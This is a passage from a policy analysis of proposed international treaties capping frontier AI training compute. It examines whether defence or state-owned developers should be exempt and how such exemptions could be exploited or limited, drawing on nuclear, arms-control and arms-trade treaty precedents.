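An exception for defence would be much easier to exploit than one for medicine. Almost any general-purpose model has a military use, and the documents that might disprove a claim to the exception would be secret. The Brussels Convention shows how such a claim can succeed without much scrutiny. If a court doubts that a ship is on government service, a certificate from the state's own diplomat is conclusive, but only for releasing the ship from arrest, and the ship can still be sued later. If a similar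 certificate released a data centre from inspection for six weeks, Calder might have finished its run by the time anyone questioned the certificate.

Negotiators of the Outer Space Treaty had a similar worry. According to a United Nations record from 1966, the Soviet delegation accepted military personnel in peaceful research on the Moon but refused military equipment, "even on the pretext" of science. The Soviet Union later gave way, partly because so much space technology had military origins. Article IV allows any equipment necessary for peaceful exploration, so an observer has to judge what the equipment is for.

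A developer might also disguise training as ordinary use of a finished model, or as a scientific simulation. Slow connections between chips would make it difficult to pass training off as ordinary use, and the technical body may restrict the numerical precision of calculations to help separate AI work from other computing. A developer could also split training into stages, because Article IV limits each run separately and doesn't clearly add up successive rounds of further training on the same model, whereas California's SB 53 does. The inspectors who approve each round above 10^22 FLOP would probably notice, but a rule that counted the total would be safer.

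### Work outside the parties' jurisdiction

"Any entity within its jurisdiction" is broad but still has limits, and the draft doesn't define "jurisdiction". If Calder sets up a subsidiary in a country that has not joined the treaty, hires local staff and trains its model there, Calder's home government could say that the subsidiary is outside its jurisdiction because it is a foreign company operating abroad.

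The draft's rules on research cover some of this. They bar parties from assisting banned research by funding it, hosting it, supplying chips or helping people to collaborate. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each government would have to stop its part if all three had joined. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further in one respect by requiring each party to extend its criminal law to its own citizens wherever they are. That duty applies to individuals, not companies. A similar clause in an AI treaty would let Calder's government prosecute engineers who went abroad to do the work, but not the local staff they trained.

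The other defence is to keep chips away from countries outside the treaty. Under the MIRI draft, parties would normally refuse to sell these countries AI chips or the machines to make them. Customers there could still rent computing from data centres inside the treaty area, which inspectors would monitor. The sales restrictions give countries a reason to join, but they can't remove chips those countries already have.

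If a country obtained enough chips, there might be little time to react. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the quickest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt data centre would take twelve. Finke therefore recommends letting parties leave on four months' notice, so that they can stay ahead of an outsider that is catching up. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, according to MIRI's *Summary*, and the other parties would use that time to ensure the departing state did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

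Finke's notice period protects a party from an outsider, while MIRI's protects the remaining parties from one that leaves, perhaps to host developers like Calder. As a last resort, Article XII of the draft would let parties sabotage or bomb facilities used to develop superintelligence, including those in countries that never joined. Those countries would not have agreed to this, so a promise among the parties not to treat such attacks as aggression would not bind them.

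## Should treaty coverage depend on the owner?

One likely reason for a government to stay away from a treaty like the MIRI draft is that it exempts no army. A treaty with an exemption for state laboratories might attract more members. Whether that would be worth it depends on how much damage the exemption would do. The case against owner-based coverage has three premises:

- A model's dangers depend little on who owns its developer.
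- A developer's label is cheaper to change than its work.
- States cannot reliably recharacterise each other's developers.

If ownership is a poor predictor of danger, an owner-based exemption allows models as dangerous as those the treaty stops. If ownership labels are also easy to change and hard to challenge, more and more developers will qualify for the exemption.

### Does the owner affect the danger?

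A defender of the exemption would answer that owners guard and use their models differently. A national laboratory may keep a model's weights on machines with no internet connection and admit only staff with security clearances. Calder, by contrast, sells access to anyone with a credit card. A model that could help somebody design a pathogen is probably safer in the laboratory.

That is a fair point about misuse by customers and thieves, and the premise is only roughly true for those risks. But the laboratory is safer because of its precautions, such as offline storage and cleared staff, which a treaty can require of everyone. If public bodies were exempt, a careless ministry would escape limits that a careful company still had to follow.

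Foreign governments may also consider a state's own AI development riskier than that of private companies. A country that fears its neighbour's army gains little from a treaty that binds only the neighbour's software companies. If the concern is that developers will lose control of a very capable model, changing who owns the developer does not reduce that risk.

### What it costs to change a label

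Real changes of ownership can be expensive. Suppose Calder is worth $20 billion and its shareholders want a 20% premium to sell. The ministry would get a $20 billion company but lose the $4 billion premium, which is far too much to pay for one $250 million training run. If a treaty exempted only laboratories the state fully owned, few companies would sell themselves to the state to qualify.

Governments would probably reject such a narrow exemption because their armed forces depend on contractors. They would want it to cover work under contract, as the American exemption for test reactors does. A contract costs far less than buying a company, so although the premise is weak for outright purchases, it is strong for the labels that states are likely to negotiate.

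Relabelling can be even easier when the old and new holders belong to the same state. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in November 1990, capped the tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons that NATO and the Soviet bloc could keep in Europe. According to *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, the Soviet Union left almost 5,500 items out of its count because they belonged to its naval infantry, coastal defence, civil defence and Strategic Rocket Forces, which it argued the counting rules did not cover. It had reassigned much of this equipment from other units, which it could do without altering the equipment.

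### Can states challenge each other's labels?

The same dispute is good evidence against the premise that states cannot recharacterise each other's activities. All 21 other signatories rejected the Soviet count. *Over my dead body!* recounts that the American ambassador, James Woolsey, told the Soviet defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, that the United States would accept it "over my dead body". The Soviet Union resubmitted much the same data in February 1991. Several governments, including the United States, delayed ratification, and in June Moscow pledged to account for the equipment and destroy a large part of it.

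The other states had advantages that they would lack under an AI treaty. Tanks are visible from the air, and both sides knew roughly how many were in dispute. The earlier treaty was also not yet in force, so governments could withhold ratification, which Moscow wanted. A dispute over who directed one of Calder's training runs would depend on evidence that the accused government controls, and it might begin years after everyone had ratified. States will sometimes win such disputes, but not reliably enough for a treaty to depend on it.

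### The case for treating defence differently

None of this helps if the states that matter most refuse to join. Governments ask for security exemptions even where little seems to be at stake. In UN talks on a plastics treaty, the United States proposed that nothing in the convention should prevent measures a party "considers necessary for the protection of national security", which would let each party judge what was necessary. A government that wants this freedom over plastic will want it over AI, although an opening proposal is weaker evidence than a refusal to sign.

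Drafters might accept an exemption for defence programmes because it could persuade more countries to join. Suppose, for illustration, that these programmes account for 10% of the world's large-scale AI training. If every country joined a treaty that exempted them, it would cover the other 90%. If countries with 60% of the training refused to join a treaty without the exemption, it would cover 40%. The stricter treaty would cover more only if re-labelling raised the exempt share from 10% to more than 60%.

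The comparison changes if the treaty is meant to prevent even one extremely dangerous model. Neither treaty looks safe by that measure, because somebody in the exempt 10% could train such a model, and so could somebody in the 60% outside the stricter treaty. The stricter treaty's members could at least refuse to sell chips to outsiders, whereas an exempt programme would be entitled to buy them. But an exemption keeps the powerful states in the treaty, where other members can press them to narrow the exemption.

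Secrecy is a more specific reason to keep inspectors away from defence work. An inspector who checks a training run may learn what data an army holds and what it wants the model to do. The inspector might also learn a better training method. If that method gave the same ability with a third of the computing, and the inspector's government copied it, the inspection would have made limits measured in FLOP easier to get round everywhere.

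Legislators have the same worry about nuclear inspections. The US Code allows the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to take wide-area environmental samples in the United States only if, among other conditions, the sampling will not give it access to anything of direct national security significance. Traces in dust or water can reveal what a facility does. But Calder may also know a dangerous training method, so the argument supports protecting sensitive information wherever it is kept, including in private companies.

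Public and private developers also answer to different people. A legislature can cut a ministry's budget and question its minister, while regulators can fine Calder, customers can sue it, and insurers can raise its premiums. Applying company rules to a ministry can be pointless, since a fine paid to its own treasury only moves money between public accounts. These differences are a good reason to enforce a limit differently for each, but not to set a higher limit for either. Secret defence projects also escape much of the scrutiny that is supposed to make public bodies trustworthy.

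The remaining argument is that civil rules can hurt defence even when they formally exempt it. *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (Cheverton, 2025) describes several ways this might happen. Rules on general-purpose models may reduce what companies can offer the armed forces. Courts may interpret civil law in ways that restrict security agencies, and compliance costs may raise the price of military systems. A public register of commercial models might also help an enemy study the models that military tools are built on. The paper mostly discusses possible effects rather than documented ones, and its sponsor, PrimerAI, sells AI software to defence customers.

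Cheverton's concern is reasonable, but it makes the exemption harder to limit. If an army buys its models from companies, exempting only the ministry does not protect the army's supply. The exemption would also have to cover those companies, which sell the same general-purpose models to other customers. An exemption wide enough to spare defence from a cap on training could therefore free most of the companies the cap was meant to restrict.

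### What exemptions did to nuclear safeguards

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) offers some evidence on whether exemptions persuade states to join. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member must accept IAEA safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections, on all its peaceful nuclear activities, but these five need not. The exemption depends on the country, so a Japanese reactor is subject to safeguards whether a utility or a ministry owns it.

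The weapon states' exemption nearly drove other countries away from the treaty. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, a State Department history and text, says that Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected in 1967. They feared that inspectors would disrupt their plants and learn their trade secrets while American competitors avoided both. On 2 December President Lyndon Johnson offered to open all American nuclear activities to the IAEA, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later, and the offers helped win over the main industrial countries.

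Those countries could accept an exemption for weapons work, but not one for their commercial rivals. An AI treaty might meet the same objection if it let Calder's foreign competitors claim a state exemption. Exemption also did not guarantee participation, since France and China stayed out of the NPT until 1992.

The voluntary offers led to few inspections. The United States and Britain had as many eligible facilities as all the non-nuclear-weapon states together, so inspecting every one would have doubled the IAEA's safeguards budget. Australia proposed that the IAEA concentrate on plants with advanced designs or particular commercial importance. In December 1980 the United States listed more than 200 eligible facilities, and the IAEA began with full inspections at three. It then switched to a different fuel plant and two different reactors about every two years until 1988.

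By 2024 the five weapon states together had ten facilities that were under safeguards or held safeguarded material, according to Hiroshima Prefecture's yearly survey of nuclear policy (2026). The United States had one, a storage site. The IAEA (2025) checked more than 1,300 facilities worldwide that year. In the five weapon states, it could draw a conclusion only about the material in selected facilities. The arrangement still causes resentment, and in 2025 non-aligned countries again called on the five to accept full safeguards (Hiroshima Prefecture, 2026).

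The American national security exclusion is a separate exemption within the voluntary offer. The United States decides which facilities qualify for inspection and can remove one later. It also accepted the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that widens inspectors' access. According to NRC's *Additional Protocol*, the American text is nearly identical to the model for other countries, apart from the exclusion. The United States also keeps the right to decide when and where to use managed access, the same kind of screening that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows (NTI, 2021).

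The exclusion formally depends on an activity's purpose, but in practice ownership and funding also matter a lot. Under *DoD Instruction 2060.03* (2019), the US Department of Defense declares none of its own activities under the Additional Protocol. The exclusion covers defence programmes the department funds and sites it owns or leases, and it can extend to a neighbouring facility if a visit there would expose one of these. Officials who lack the information to judge a facility must exclude it until they have enough. They should try managed access first, but they can withdraw even a site already under safeguards.

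A contractor can benefit from a national security exclusion without asking for it. Under *National security exclusion*, a section of the Pentagon's purchasing rules (DFARS), when a contractor has to report an activity under the protocol, the programme manager must either assess whether and how inspectors could have access or justify in writing why they should have none. If an AI treaty had the same rule, Calder's defence contract could keep inspectors out of its data centre.

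The exclusion weakens the NPT relatively little, because everybody knows that the United States has nuclear weapons and inspectors are not there to discover them. It would weaken an AI treaty much more, because the states most likely to demand the exclusion would also have the largest training runs.

Non-nuclear-weapon states have a smaller exemption. The NPT forbids them to make nuclear explosives but allows other military uses of nuclear material, such as submarine reactors. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement lets a state take material out of safeguards for such a use. The state must confirm that the use breaks no earlier promise of peaceful use and that it will not make explosives from the material while it is exempt. It agrees with the IAEA on the period or circumstances of the exemption and keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt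 material. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The agency has no power to approve the military activity or to see classified details of it.

The drawback is that inspectors cannot check the material for a period, and some submarine reactors use uranium that is also suitable for bombs. However, the agency still knows how much material is outside its inspections. An AI treaty could also keep its inspectors informed of how much is exempt, but the rest of paragraph 14 would not suit it well. Powering a submarine is a different activity from building a bomb, whereas an army that trains a model above a training cap is doing exactly what the cap forbids.

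### Owning something that can be copied

The Arms Trade Treaty comes closer to a true owner-based exemption. The treaty, in force since 2014, requires states to assess exports of conventional weapons such as tanks, warships and small arms, and to refuse any that carry an overriding risk of consequences such as serious human rights violations. Article 2(3) excludes the movement of arms "by, or on behalf of, a State Party for its use" as long as the arms "remain under that State Party's ownership" (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Arms Trade Treaty*, 2015).

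A government can therefore send its own tanks to its troops abroad, even on a private company's ship, without treating the shipment as an export. If it sells the tanks to an ally on arrival, the exemption no longer applies. *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2015), a legal analysis, argues that lending them isn't exempt either, even though the government still owns them, because the movement must be for the state's own use.

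Suppose an AI treaty let public bodies exceed its limit on similar terms. Calder trains a model for the ministry, which owns the weights and every right in them. If an army gives away a tank, it has one fewer, and somebody can count the rest. But a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte portable drive, and the ministry still has the original after Calder makes a copy. The ministry could even license Calder to run the copy for banks while keeping all the property rights, so a condition based on ownership alone would never end the exemption.

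The requirement that the model be for the state's own use would help more, because a bank's customer service is hardly the ministry's own use. But a ministry of economics might say it had the model trained to make local businesses more productive. A court granted the cargo ship *Pesaro* immunity on similar reasoning.

Drafters could base the exemption on custody of the model instead of ownership. The exemption would last only while every copy of the weights, every modified version and every model trained on the model's output stayed on machines under the state's control, for use by the state's own staff. If any of these left the state's control, the original training run would count as a breach of the treaty. The ministry would have a strong reason to guard the weights, even from its own contractor.

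Checking this would be harder than counting forty tanks in a depot, because an inspector cannot prove that nobody has a second copy of a file. A search for identical files would also miss a copy whose parameters Calder had slightly changed. Inspectors might do better to look at what Calder sells. If it launched a model far more capable than its declared training could explain, they could ask where the model came from. By then, though, customers might be using it, and punishing the ministry would not get the copies back.

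Custody would also do nothing about the outsourcing route, where Calder lawfully owns the weights and the ministry only subscribes.

### Three designs between exemption and equality

Drafters who cannot get identical treatment for everyone have some intermediate options.

| Design | A ministry turns to a private firm | A firm seeks a state sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| One limit for all, with lighter inspection at declared defence sites | No gain, because the firm has the same limit | No exemption, but less chance of getting caught |
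| Exempt computing counts against a national ceiling | No gain if private firms have their own limit or their work for the state counts too | The firm competes with ministries for a fixed allowance |
| A new examination when a project changes hands | Covers a purchase of the model, but may miss a subscription | Covers a firm that keeps the model after its contract ends |

The MIRI draft already has a version of the first design. To keep developers from hiding forbidden runs at defence sites, a treaty could fix the list of sites in advance, with the number of chips at each, and apply the lighter rules to any addition only after a year. Calder could not then get the lighter rules by moving onto an army base just before a large run. (The Pentagon's freedom to withdraw facilities from nuclear inspection at short notice would be a poor model.) Inspectors could also continue the checks that reveal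 least, such as counting chips, measuring power use and confirming that groups of chips have only slow connections between them.

For a national ceiling, the treaty could borrow from paragraph 14 and require each state to report how much computing it had exempted. Counting chips would be simpler than counting FLOP, because inspectors would not need to know what the chips were doing. At the speed assumed for the MIRI limits, 10,000 H100 chips could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If a country could exempt only that many chips, a sponsored Calder run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would occupy all of them for nearly eight months. The ministry would have to put its own projects aside, which would make it more reluctant to lend Calder its exemption.

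Even with a ceiling, one project could use the entire allowance to train a model 300 times larger than the MIRI limit, so the treaty would need a second cap, on individual runs. Every member might also want an allowance. If 50 countries each had 10,000 exempt chips, the total would be 500,000. Giving allowances only to a few powerful states would reduce the total but cause the same grievance that the NPT has caused since 1967. Governments would also argue over which chips to count, as they did over the naval infantry's tanks.

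Re-examination would take place when a model passes from one status to the other. The trigger could be a sale of shares, the end of a contract or a transfer of weights. New York already requires large developers to update their disclosures when ownership changes, but a treaty would have to require approval before the transfer. Without approval, Calder could not keep an oversized model after its contract with the ministry ended, and the ministry could not buy one that it had no right to train. Subscriptions would need a separate trigger. The duty to re-examine would also have to be permanent, because a model does not wear out. Nuclear safeguards, by contrast, end once material has been consumed or diluted past any relevant use.

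A single limit with lighter inspection at defence sites is the best of these designs. It gives a ministry no reason to hire Calder for forbidden work, and Calder would gain only lighter inspection, which would make violations easier to hide. A ceiling is worth considering if a powerful state will not join without an exemption. Re-examination would improve either design, but it is not enough on its own because it happens after the model has been trained.

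### Where ownership can still matter

A treaty can use ownership to settle administrative details without making the limit depend on it. Both public and private bodies must report under the American Additional Protocol. The NRC explains that its licensees report to it, while the Commerce Department runs the national database and collects information from the Energy Department about that department's facilities. The agency responsible for a site arranges inspectors' visits. Under a similar system, selling Calder to the ministry would change where Calder sent its reports and which agency handled its inspections.

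Ownership could also determine who pays for inspections. An AI treaty might charge companies fees and let governments cover their own laboratories through their contributions to the treaty body. Suppose Calder would save $2 million a year in fees by becoming government-owned. That is hardly a reason to sell the company, and it is far less than the $400 million that an exemption from the limit was worth in the earlier example.

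Reporting rules need more care, because a gap in them can become an exemption in practice. Article 13(3) of the Arms Trade Treaty lets states leave national security information out of their annual reports. If an AI treaty let ministries leave out the size of their training runs, the limit would still bind them in law, but nobody else could tell whether they had kept to it. Drafters can let a ministry report through a different office and keep a run's purpose and data confidential, as long as the treaty body learns how large the run was.
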